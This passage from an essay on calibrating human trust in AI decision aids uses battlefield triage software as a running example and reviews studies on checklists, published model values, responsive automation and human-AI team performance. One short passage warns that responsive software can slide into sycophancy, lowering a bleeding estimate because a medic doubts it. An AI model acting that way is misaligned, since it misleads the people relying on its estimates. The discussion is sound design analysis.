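You and Zhou recommend matching control to the task. A system could handle routine, low-risk actions automatically and give clear feedback. It should offer an immediate undo or review for routine actions with serious consequences, and ask for confirmation before rare, high-risk ones. This is sensible, but undo only helps with mistakes that people notice in time and can reverse. A patient can correct a false entry in a medicine log, but a medic can't give a helicopter seat to a different soldier after take-off. Triage software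 that assigned seats would need to ask for confirmation before then and give the medic enough time to read what she was confirming.

The study measured people's impressions and did not test whether they caught the system's errors. An undo button could even lead them to check less, if it made them think they could fix any mistake.

### Explaining what the aid is for

Some designers have tried to address purpose, Lee and See's third basis of trust, with checklists. One is the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which adapts US intelligence agencies' standards for written reports. People rate a system from poor to excellent on nine criteria: its sources, treatment of uncertainty, separation of evidence from assumptions, coverage of alternatives, relevance to the user, logic, handling of change over time, accuracy and visual displays.

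Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, built two versions of each of two tools, one designed to score well on MAST and the other to score badly. They analysed data from 146 airport security officers who used the first tool to match faces with identity photographs. Officers with the high-scoring version trusted it more (4.62 out of 7, compared with 4.18) and took two seconds longer over each pair of photographs. They were right 77% of the time, compared with 75%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

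The second tool helped 23 intelligence analysts search news reports for a terrorist plot. Analysts who used the high-scoring version rated it higher for purpose (4.09 compared with 2.77). Their own reports scored slightly lower (2.82 out of 5 compared with 3.33), though with so few analysts the difference could easily be chance. People therefore trusted the systems that followed the checklist more, but those systems did not clearly help them make better decisions. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between MAST and appropriate trust is still an open question.

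In *PADTHAI-MM*, Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned the checklist into a design process, using the analysts' tool as their example. A team decides which tasks the system should help with, sets target ratings for the nine criteria, and designs features to meet them. It then tests mock-ups and working prototypes with users and revises the design if the ratings fall short. Of the pages in the finished tool, the "About" page, which described the platform and its technology, was most strongly associated with purpose ratings. This result comes from the same 23 analysts, and the purpose questions largely measure faith in a system, so it doesn't show that the analysts understood what the designers intended.

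None of the nine criteria covers whether a system gives weight to the same things as its user. The closest is relevance, which concerns whether the output meets the user's needs. Triage software with documented data and a display of its uncertainty could score well even if nobody is told whom it puts first. A designer could fix this by also asking whom the system favours when it cannot help everyone, and who decided that.

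### Publishing a model's intended values

Developers of general-purpose AI have begun to answer broader versions of that question in public. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. Anthropic's constitution similarly states how its Claude models should act and why.

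These documents give users information about purpose that a record of errors could not. But they are necessarily general. Two medics could both endorse harm minimisation and still disagree about whether to evacuate the soldier closest to death or the one most likely to survive. The documents also describe what a developer intends, and a model may not always behave that way.

We don't know how many users read such statements, or whether those who do change how much they rely on a model. The indirect evidence is discouraging. The examples in Ventura and colleagues' introduction made little difference to people's trust. Narayanan found that people did not rely more on an AI that merely claimed to share their values, and people relied less on an AI when Gao and colleagues showed them a chart of its values.

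The statements may be more useful to people who test or buy AI systems. Jacovi and colleagues argue that warranted trust requires a "contract" that an AI can keep or break, and a published statement can supply one if it is specific enough. An army could require the maker of triage software to state that the software ignores a casualty's unit, then test it on pairs of cases that differ only in unit. Medics would benefit from the test even if they never read the statement.

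### Responding to people's goals

Erin Chiou and John Lee argue that calibrating trust is too narrow a goal for designers. According to their paper *Trusting Automation* (2023), research on calibration mostly examines how automation influences people and neglects how people can influence automation. That focus made sense for a pump that could do only one thing. More capable systems work alongside people whose goals may conflict with the system's or change during the task. Chiou and Lee therefore want designers to support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to people's goals and helps resolve conflicts between those goals and its own.

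Their framework has four parts: the situation in which people decide, the signals they and the automation exchange, the sequence of their interactions and the strategies they adopt. Suppose a medic moves a soldier up the software's evacuation list. Software designed only to calibrate her trust might show her how accurate its bleeding estimates are. Responsive software might also ask whether she is prioritizing the soldier closest to death, show who would lose a seat as a result, and offer to apply the same rule to everyone else.

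Bhat and colleagues' adaptive robot adviser provides some support for this idea, at least when the adviser started with a poor estimate of people's priorities. But the adviser inferred those priorities from people's choices without discussing them, so the study tested only a small part of what Chiou and Lee propose.

Responsiveness can easily turn into sycophancy. The software should change its ranking when the medic changes her priority, but it should not lower its estimate of the chance that a soldier is bleeding just because she doubts it. Designers can protect against this by letting users adjust how the software weighs patients but requiring new evidence to change its medical estimates.

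### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two when the task was to make a decision, while the results were more favourable when it was to create something. Combinations also tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

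The medic's 100 disagreements with the software help explain the last pattern. She accepted 75% of its right advice and rejected 75% of its wrong advice, which made her right about 75 soldiers when the software alone would have been right about 60. Suppose better software is right in 90 of their disagreements and her two rates stay the same. She is still right about 75 soldiers, but she would be right about 90 if she followed the software every time. If she still rejected 75% of its wrong advice, she would have to accept about 92% of its right advice to match it.

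AI has improved greatly since the experiments in the meta-analysis, so on many tasks with right answers, a person now has to be much better at telling good advice from bad to improve on the AI's answers. Newer studies suggest that people often lack this skill. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants rejected only about 40% of wrong advice. Bad advice also misled people in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, while the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study rarely accepted good advice when they needed it. These studies are too different to combine into a new average, but they show people accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice, the two faults that hold back human-AI combinations.

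One response is to divide the work instead of having a person review every answer. The software could estimate who is bleeding, and the medic could examine only soldiers about whom she has evidence the software lacks, such as a wound the monitor cannot detect. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison gives no similar guidance on who should fly out first, because that question has no agreed answer.
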